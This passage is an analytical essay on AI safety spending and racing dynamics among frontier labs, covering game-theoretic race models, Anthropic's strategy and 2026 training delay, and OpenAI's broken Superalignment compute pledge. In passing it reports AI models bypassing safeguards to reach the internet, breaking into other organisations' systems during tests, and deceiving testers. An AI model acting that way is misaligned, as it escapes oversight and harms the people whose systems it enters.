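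How much safety the teams give up depends on three quantities. One is the number of teams, *n*. Another is enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The last is µ, the range over which the teams' capabilities vary, which is high when skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses:

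safety = µ / (*e* · *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of ½, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%, and with five it is 80%. The third team is as careful as the other two, so comparing their safety levels would not show that it adds risk. Its entry still raises the risk, because all three teams now take fewer precautions than the original two did. With only two teams, halving the enmity between them reduces the chance of a disaster to zero.

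Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Their model is very simple, though. It treats every increase in safety as a loss of speed, which is not true of work that improves both, and it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

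Gan includes the safety share explicitly in a scenario where three labs race. Each lab starts by using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety and the rest for customers. The race runs from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

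| Industry in Gan's scenario | Safety share | Capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs racing | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Three labs racing | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common rule that slows every lab | 5% | 0.06% | 6% |

Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the danger, but the labs respond by doing more capabilities research. A slow-moving industry with a 5% share is much safer than a racing industry with a 25% share. Under the common rule, the same period takes 69 months instead of 18, so the labs have much longer to learn about safety.

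The labs in this scenario probably respond too strongly. They use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capabilities research, which leaves none for customers. Gan doesn't count the revenue they would lose. A real lab needs customers to pay for its research, so it could not speed up nearly as much.

Gan also models what happens when safety research becomes more productive while the safety share stays at 5%. A 25% improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, this risk compensation cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain, so most of the benefit remained.

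Safety research can also make slowing down more attractive. In Gan's model, a delay reduces risk only because labs use the extra time to learn about safety, and without that learning no lab would want to wait. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that a slowdown is easier to sustain when safety advances faster. A lab that produces useful safety research might therefore give its competitors more reason to wait, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

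### Helping the more careful lab

An investor or employee who wants to reduce risk might reasonably choose the more careful of two labs. Jensen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving one developer cheaper computing power. They treated a developer as more careful if it believed safety was harder to achieve. When one developer was much more careful than its competitor, helping it was usually better than helping the competitor. When it was only somewhat more careful, the help often made a disaster more likely.

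A lab with a larger safety share can do more harm because of how its competitor responds. If the careful lab gets cheaper chips, its competitor falls behind and may cut safety spending to catch up. The careful lab will spend some of its savings on safety, but perhaps not enough to make up for the competitor's cuts. Very large subsidies worked better, because the favoured lab got so far ahead that it could stop worrying about the race and spend freely on safety. Redwood Research similarly argues that more capable developers will often spend more on safety, although their advantage shrinks as their ideas spread to other companies.

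The results depend on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues also considered labs that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, and found that in many cases it was better to help the less careful lab. That lab was more likely to cut corners under pressure, so relieving the pressure on it did more good. They found these patterns by solving many examples of the model on a computer, and did not prove them mathematically. They also assumed that every lab wants to win, and a lab that cared only about safety would behave differently.

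Some evidence suggests that people react to falling behind in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because this was a game, the result supports the general mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be at a real lab.

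Competitors don't always respond to caution by speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its competitor also stops. A lab that visibly slows down could then persuade others to follow. When the danger is low compared with the profit, each firm continues regardless of what the other does, so one lab's caution achieves much less.

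### Safety methods that only careful labs use

Another argument is that more research on safety methods could make a reckless lab more likely to end up in front, if labs are free to ignore those methods. Only careful labs will adopt them, and those labs will fall behind if the methods take time or computing power. A small lead may then grow, because a lab with a better model can attract more investment and use the model to speed up its own research.

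Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab are equally likely to build the first really dangerous system. The chance of a disaster is 5% if the careful lab builds it first and 20% if the reckless one does, so the overall chance is 12.5%. Researchers then find a method that halves the chance of a disaster at any lab that uses it. Only the careful lab adopts the method, which slows it enough that its chance of being first falls to 30%. The overall chance of a disaster rises to about 14.8%, even though the careful lab has become safer and probably has a larger safety share.

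The result depends on how much the method slows the careful lab. In this example, the method reduces the overall risk as long as the careful lab keeps at least a 43% chance of being first. If the reckless lab adopts it too and neither gains an advantage, the chance of a disaster halves to 6.25%. A method that causes little delay is therefore better because the careful lab keeps more of its lead and the method is more likely to appeal to the reckless lab.

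There are good reasons to doubt that adoption would be so uneven. Even reckless labs want products that follow instructions and don't misreport their work, so they have a commercial reason to use much of the research that counts as joint work. A serious accident at one company could put customers off AI altogether, so labs may also want their competitors to be safe, which would give them a reason to share safety research while keeping capabilities research secret. Labs with quite different attitudes to safety have so far stayed fairly close in capability, which suggests that being careful has not yet slowed any of them very much.

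The argument is most convincing for expensive measures with no commercial benefit, such as waiting months before using a new model. Even then, it supports requiring those measures by law more than it supports doing less safety research. A law would slow the reckless lab too, and legislators can only require methods that somebody has already developed.

### When the share would rank labs correctly

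Ranking labs by safety share would correctly order their net effects on AI risk only if the labs counted joint work in the same way, did safety work of similar quality, did capabilities work that made a similar difference to the field, and drew similar responses from competitors. Even then, a difference in the labs' sizes could reverse the order.

Suppose that *c* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5 at every lab, with *k* and *a* still at 1 and 4, so the break-even share is about 13%. A lab with a total effort of 100 and a safety share of 5% has a net effect of +18.5. One with a total effort of 1,000 and a share of 10% has a net effect of +70, so it does nearly four times as much harm despite its larger share. A lab with a share of 15% lowers risk whatever its size, so its net effect is better than either of theirs. When two labs differ only in size and safety share, the one with the larger share is certain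 to have the better net effect if the break-even share lies between theirs.

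## Does a safety-minded lab at the frontier lower risk or raise it?

Most arguments about Anthropic concern effects that nobody has measured, such as how much it speeds up other companies and how much it makes them more careful. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first, and it has since become one of the leading developers. Supporters think its example improves the whole industry, while critics think it has added a strong competitor to a dangerous race and made that race look respectable. Both could accept the same figure for the share of its effort spent on safety, because they disagree about how competitors, governments and the public respond to the company.

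### The race to the top

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a race to the top that works through published safety methods, public analyses of risk, arguments for regulation and competition for staff. He describes recruitment in the most detail. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

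Amodei denies that this is a plan to rush out safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy has a "real tension", because a company in the lead has more influence over its competitors but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December that better practice elsewhere doesn't make up for the extra speed, because he considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low. He likes the recruitment idea, but he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice just to please the company, which would give competitors a false idea of what matters to recruits.

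He also points out that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei grants this in a footnote, saying that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. But Anthropic had earlier said, after a White House agreement in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better.

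Whether Anthropic should lead depends on how much influence it would lose by being in second place. Suppose a company in second place has 80% of the leader's influence on safety and speeds up the field half as much. Second place is then better if the harm the leader does by speeding up the field is more than 40% of the good it does through its influence. Nobody has measured these quantities, but people who think AI progress is very dangerous will usually prefer second place.

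### Have other labs copied Anthropic?

The best-known practice that other labs may have copied is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. Under it, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Anthropic might therefore have had to pause while its competitors carried on.

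OpenAI followed with a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and Meta and xAI released theirs in early 2025. Amodei's theory predicts this order of events. The order also supports thezvi's point about second place, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models when Anthropic published its policy.

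The dates do not show that Anthropic caused the others to act. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the labs had another reason to write them. Early drafts and emails from inside the other companies would be better evidence, since they might show whether the people who wrote OpenAI's framework were responding to Anthropic, to a government or to their own staff. Some of these records could come out in court. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Even complete records would not show what the industry would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

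In a more recent example, which is easier to trace, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Labs seem least likely to imitate a safety-minded competitor where Amodei's mechanisms are weakest. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2, a model that it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company's documentation did not mention any safety tests before release, though DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. Such tests matter more than usual for this model because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic for few of the same people, so recruitment probably puts little pressure on it. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, worried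 that DeepSeek's apparent negligence would give American companies an excuse to cut corners too.

Labs may also copy a weaker standard. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*. She also criticized the original policy for focusing too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

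The pledge to pause was the part of the policy that could have set Anthropic back the most. A lab can test its models and publish long reports without slowing down, but it would lose ground to competitors if it kept a promise to pause. Removing the pledge also made it easier for other labs to go without one. Anyone can check whether they have by comparing their policies from before and after February 2026. If several of them also weakened their commitments, that would suggest Anthropic's example can lower standards as well as raise them.

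Anthropic's influence on the law is also disputed. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version when regulation was very unpopular. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner whose criticisms thezvi lists, objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought it had some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Lobbying records and successive drafts could show which account is closer to the truth, so this dispute is probably easier to settle than the others about Anthropic's influence.

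### How close are Anthropic's competitors?

Anthropic adds little speed to the field if other companies would have built similar models soon afterwards. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Claude disappeared tomorrow, customers could buy something about as good from OpenAI almost immediately. This suggests that *c* in the formula for net effect, the fraction of a lab's capabilities work that nobody else would have done, is low.

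But Anthropic has itself affected the gap between companies today. Its competitors may be close behind because they have spent years trying to keep up with it. Without competition from Claude, OpenAI might have moved more slowly, or it might have moved faster if the people who founded Anthropic had stayed there. Release dates show how far apart the labs are, but not how much of each lab's speed is a response to the others.

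Critics often look for evidence in the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, which draws heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. Some colleagues wanted to scale the models up gradually. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train the largest possible model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety. He used 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips for GPT-3, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Four of Anthropic's seven founders also co-published the *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and with the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Competitors could read this as advice to build bigger models.

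The essay disputes the usual defence that somebody else would have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, but its executives refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited for proof that such models could make money. The essay guesses that OpenAI's existence, including the years of scaling that made ChatGPT possible, brought a product like it forward by at least a few years. Paul Christiano's guess that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the release of one chatbot, built from a model that already existed, and measures the effect on AGI.

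None of this counts toward Anthropic's net effect, because it happened before the company existed. GPT-3 would have been just as influential if Amodei had then retired. The essay also states that it isn't a balanced analysis. It does show that a small group at a frontier lab can sometimes do what nobody else would have done for years. It also shows that Amodei has used the need for a safe lead as a reason to hurry before, which is a reason to be wary of similar arguments from him now. But the example is a poor guide to how replaceable Anthropic is in 2026, because hardly anyone else would pay for enormous language models in 2019, whereas the world's largest technology companies now compete to do so.

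The more current charge comes from the Center for AI Safety, which says that Anthropic, by concentrating on programming, has advanced recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) more aggressively than any other company. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This shows that the company's own work has sped up, but not that it has sped up anyone else's. If METR could make the same measurement at OpenAI and Google, it might find that they had doubled their pace on their own, which would suggest that Anthropic made little difference. The charge would be much stronger if they had sped up only after copying Anthropic's methods.

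In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that period. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of acceleration does more harm today than it did in 2023, including any acceleration that Anthropic causes by being ahead.

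Both sides tend to forget that replaceability also applies to safety work. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026), written after OpenAI slowed its training in August, argues that "safety is the product" because a company that sells unreliable models won't last long. If so, even a lab with no particular concern for humanity would do a good deal of safety work. The essay on Anthropic's founders makes the same point about RLHF, since Microsoft improved its Sydney chatbot's behaviour after the public reacted badly. Anthropic's defenders therefore can't call its capabilities work replaceable while counting all its safety work as extra. Research that doesn't help sell anything, such as a published account of how a lab's own model deceived its testers, is probably the least replaceable.

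### What the delays of 2026 cost

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of safety. His main example, from his October reply to Calvin, is a group of models called Mythos, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had such models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, so that companies could fix their systems first. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by doing this. He also mentions Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and its filters for dangerous biology, which are so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

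These choices probably did cost money, but holding back a release is different from slowing down. It keeps a dangerous model from the public, while the lab's own researchers can go on using it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is a better test of whether the company will slow the race, because it applies to training. It was meant mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

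Six weeks is substantial compared with the size of the lead, which is the measure Amodei uses. It is half of the lead if the nearest competitor is three months behind, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. It is small compared with how much faster Anthropic now works. At twice its old pace, the company could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The delay also affects only one stage of training, so other research can continue.

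Outsiders have good reason to ask whether the pause was really a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a sham, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly.

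There is some evidence that the delay is real. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's plans and computing records could confirm the delay, but they would find it harder to judge whether the company could have started in November or would have needed the six weeks anyway.

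We can infer very little about the cost of waiting from the company's share price. Shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, Ortutay reported. That might suggest investors saw no harm in waiting, but on the same day MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones, which forces some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic also kept selling new products throughout the autumn, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its listing.

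OpenAI has paused more often, though mostly after something went wrong. In August it stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of them had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses are stronger evidence that accidents can slow a lab down than that Anthropic's example can.

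It is unclear whether competitors took advantage of these pauses or joined them. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked briefly paused, although no company had formally agreed to slow down. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month, so the two companies were not waiting for each other in any strong sense.

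A race to the top should lead competitors to match Anthropic's delay. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, as Lotz reported. These proposals show agreement in principle, but a matching delay would be much better evidence of a race to the top. If a competitor instead trains a stronger model during the six weeks and overtakes Anthropic, the delay may have done little except change which lab leads.

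The incidents of 2026 make it harder to rank the labs by how careful they are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Google disclosed its cases from May only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's greater interest in safety did not prevent the break-ins, but it may explain why the company looked for them so thoroughly.

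### Do safety teams weaken the case for restrictions?

Some critics think safety researchers do harm simply by working at a frontier lab. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that a lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. He wants 80,000 Hours and similar groups to stop recommending jobs at the labs. He thinks people who worry about AI would then see that they may have to restrict the companies instead of joining them. He would consider it an improvement if the labs then hired less talented and less respectable people.

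80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turned down the job, the lab would hire someone less skilled and less concerned. The safetywashing would continue slightly less convincingly, and beliefs within the company would shift as worried people stopped joining. The same commenter thought a capabilities engineer who warns of disaster may be more persuasive than a safety researcher, whose colleagues expect such warnings.

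Other critics make the argument about Anthropic as a whole. In *Anthropic delenda est*, the activist Elmore writes that the company has spread the premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely, as long as Anthropic builds it. The commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", meaning that Anthropic makes the problem look solvable by working on it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports Shapira's argument that if the most worried company is building AI, everyone else can feel free to do so. Shapira does not doubt that Anthropic's employees are sincere. By contrast, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening people to get rules that suited it.

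Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the labs' warnings can distract people from current harms. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside other dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Recent events only partly fit these arguments. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon's warning probably carried more weight because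 he had worked at the labs, so hiring worried people can also strengthen the case for restrictions, though in his case it did so because he left. A safety researcher who stays and says nothing in public may have the effect that Ellen fears.

Anthropic's reputation has not protected it from criticism either. The day before its listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have since signed it, including Nobel laureates. Some signers want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

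The Center still believes that Anthropic benefits from a "halo effect", partly because of money. It says that the company's leaders built most of the organisations that work on AI safety and are almost their only funders, so people keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which will increase their influence. One could test whether funding keeps people quiet by comparing what funded and unfunded organisations say about Anthropic, although people who already agree with the company may be more likely to apply for its founders' money.

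A survey experiment could test the broader claim. Researchers could tell half of a sample of voters or legislators' staff about the labs' safety teams, then ask everyone whether they support strict limits on AI. If the informed half were clearly less willing to restrict the companies, that would support Ellen's argument. But no survey could show which laws governments would have passed if safety researchers had refused to work at the labs.

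### If no lab's safety work is good enough

The case for Anthropic also depends on how much difference a careful lab can make. In 2025 two nonprofits graded the leading companies, and Anthropic did best in both, with a C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 out of 100 from Safer AI. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). In thezvi's opinion, Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone.

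A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the effect of having Anthropic in the race. If three labs are equally likely to build the decisive system first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds it and 60% if anyone else does, the overall chance is about 67%. Without Anthropic, it is 60%. If Anthropic's example raises the other two labs' chances from 60% to 65%, the overall chance rises to 70%. But if the extra competition instead makes every lab hastier and lowers each of the original chances by seven points, the overall chance falls to about 60%, the same as without Anthropic.

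For someone who thinks present methods will almost certainly fail, the figures might be 6% for Anthropic and 5% for the others. Anthropic's presence would then improve the chance of a good outcome by only a third of a percentage point, and even a little extra haste would cancel that gain. This explains why people can agree on how careful Anthropic is and how close its competitors are, yet disagree completely about whether it should exist. Experiments on current models can provide some evidence about which figures are closer to the truth, but the decisive evidence would be how a superintelligent system behaves, which nobody can observe in time for it to help.

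Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism but joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He doesn't think any private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and he would support a well-designed global restriction. He sees only one good reason to build superintelligence now, which is that somebody else would build it anyway.

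Carlsmith nevertheless believes that Anthropic does more good than harm on average, though with less confidence than he would like. A frontier lab can demonstrate good practice, study the most powerful models and share the results, publish evidence of danger, and support sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh the harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he admits that this thought experiment might mislead him, because he would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. So many safety researchers work there that their absence from universities, governments and other labs could be a serious loss.

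Carlsmith's decision to join did not depend on this judgement. He knows people who he thinks do good at organisations more harmful than Anthropic, so an employee can reduce risk even at a lab that increases it. He also considered whether Anthropic should stop, in the hope that other labs would reason the same way and stop too. He rejected this because some competitors seem determined to continue regardless of what others do. Still, he thought a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

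He was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing if that would cripple its business. Three months after he joined, the company dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't, which suggests he was right. The six-week delay shows that it will accept a smaller setback without having promised to. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that moment. Anthropic will face a modest test in January 2027. If the new security and alignment measures aren't ready by then, it will have to either extend the delay while its competitors train or decide that the measures are good enough.

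## What does the safety share still tell us?

A lab's safety share can show what its managers are willing to give up for safety, though it can't settle whether the world would be better off without the lab. A chip that runs a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve a customer at the same time, and chips are scarce even at rich companies. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too few credits to test their ideas.

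Safety research also needs a minimum of people and computing power. For example, a team needs chips to train a deceptive model on purpose and test whether the lab's methods detect the deception. Extra resources don't guarantee results, but a lab that spends almost nothing on an expensive problem is very unlikely to solve it.

### A costly signal

Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it is too expensive for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Moving a twentieth of a lab's computing power to safety costs much more than publishing an essay about the dangers of AI, so it is better evidence that the lab cares about safety.

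Suppose such a move would delay a lab's products and cost it $500 million in profit, but bring in $200 million by improving its reputation with customers and recruits. A lab that cared only about profit wouldn't do it. If a lab does it anyway, its managers must think the research itself is worth at least $300 million.

Safety spending shows less about a lab's priorities when the research also has commercial value. Suppose the research would otherwise lose the lab $300 million, but it also makes the lab's models easier to sell and so earns another $400 million. The lab then makes a profit of $100 million, and a lab with no interest in safety would do the same research. Outsiders therefore learn more about a lab's priorities from its spending on research with no commercial use than from its spending on RLHF, which also helps sell models.

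The safety share is also weaker evidence when a lab is under pressure. thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. A lab that expands its safety team because a regulator or an angry customer insists may still reduce risk, but the expansion shows little about what the lab would do without that pressure.

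### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to send such a signal. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's work was in addition to the company's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

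Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it got far less than 20% in the company's regular computing budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. They said that executives also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between those reviews. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

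According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in a 2026 investigation of OpenAI that the team had received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

The pledge was worded so vaguely that even this is hard to judge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the company promised a fixed amount, not a share of what it had later.

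The table shows what share of OpenAI's computing power would have gone to alignment under each reading, assuming that OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and that its supply then tripled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

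On this assumption, OpenAI could have kept even the most generous version of its promise while the safety share fell below 1%. The tripling is hypothetical, and "secured" might have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger. But any fast-growing lab can make a fixed amount sound much bigger than it will turn out to be.

OpenAI could be defended further, but not very convincingly. The company had said that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so the Superalignment team's chips might not have been the only ones used for it. The four years also don't end until July 2027, and 1–2% in the first year fits the third row of the table. But OpenAI described the team as its main bet on the problem, then refused its requests for chips and closed it before the first year was over.

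### What people learned from the broken promise

The pledge exposed OpenAI's failure to turn a public promise into an internal budget. The team had to compete for chips every quarter like everybody else, and it usually lost. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, but on either account the promise depended on executives who were free to ignore it.

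The shortage also limited the research. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's AI agents took up in 2026. But a source told Kahn that the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This is some of the best evidence that inputs matter, because it comes from people who had a research plan and couldn't carry it out.

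OpenAI's published 20% pledge gave outsiders a figure against which to assess Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power. Without it, the complaint would have been hard to assess, since researchers everywhere want more computing power. If OpenAI had promised only to take alignment very seriously, nobody could have shown that it broke that promise.

Still, the figure was no use to outsiders until insiders talked, and a promise that only anonymous employees can check is much weaker than one an auditor can check. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

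The affair reveals less about OpenAI's net effect on risk. We don't know what the team would have discovered with ten times as many chips, or what OpenAI did with the chips it held back. Closing the team didn't necessarily end its work, because OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Holmes considered in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* whether this might be better than keeping them apart, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building the models may find it easier to get their methods adopted. But the move made the safety share harder to measure, because there was no longer a separate team whose chips anyone could count.

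A broad label can hide just as much about what a lab is working on. When The Irish Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, replied that "long-term, foundational research" still received most of its computing power and investment. That may be true, but such research includes work towards an AI that does research on its own, which is capabilities work under almost any definition.

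### A third of the budget

Some researchers want to require labs to spend a minimum share on safety. In a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton did much of the work behind modern AI.

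They reasoned that companies were spending vast sums to make AI more powerful and far less to make it safe. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that improving models won't by itself solve some problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't check. If a third of spending went to safety, the amount would be comparable to spending on capabilities.

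Reaching a third would also require Anthropic to raise safety's share of its research computing power more than fivefold, from 6%. In the first half of 2026, a third would have been about $2 billion, while 6%, the share it reported for one week in July, would have been around $360 million.

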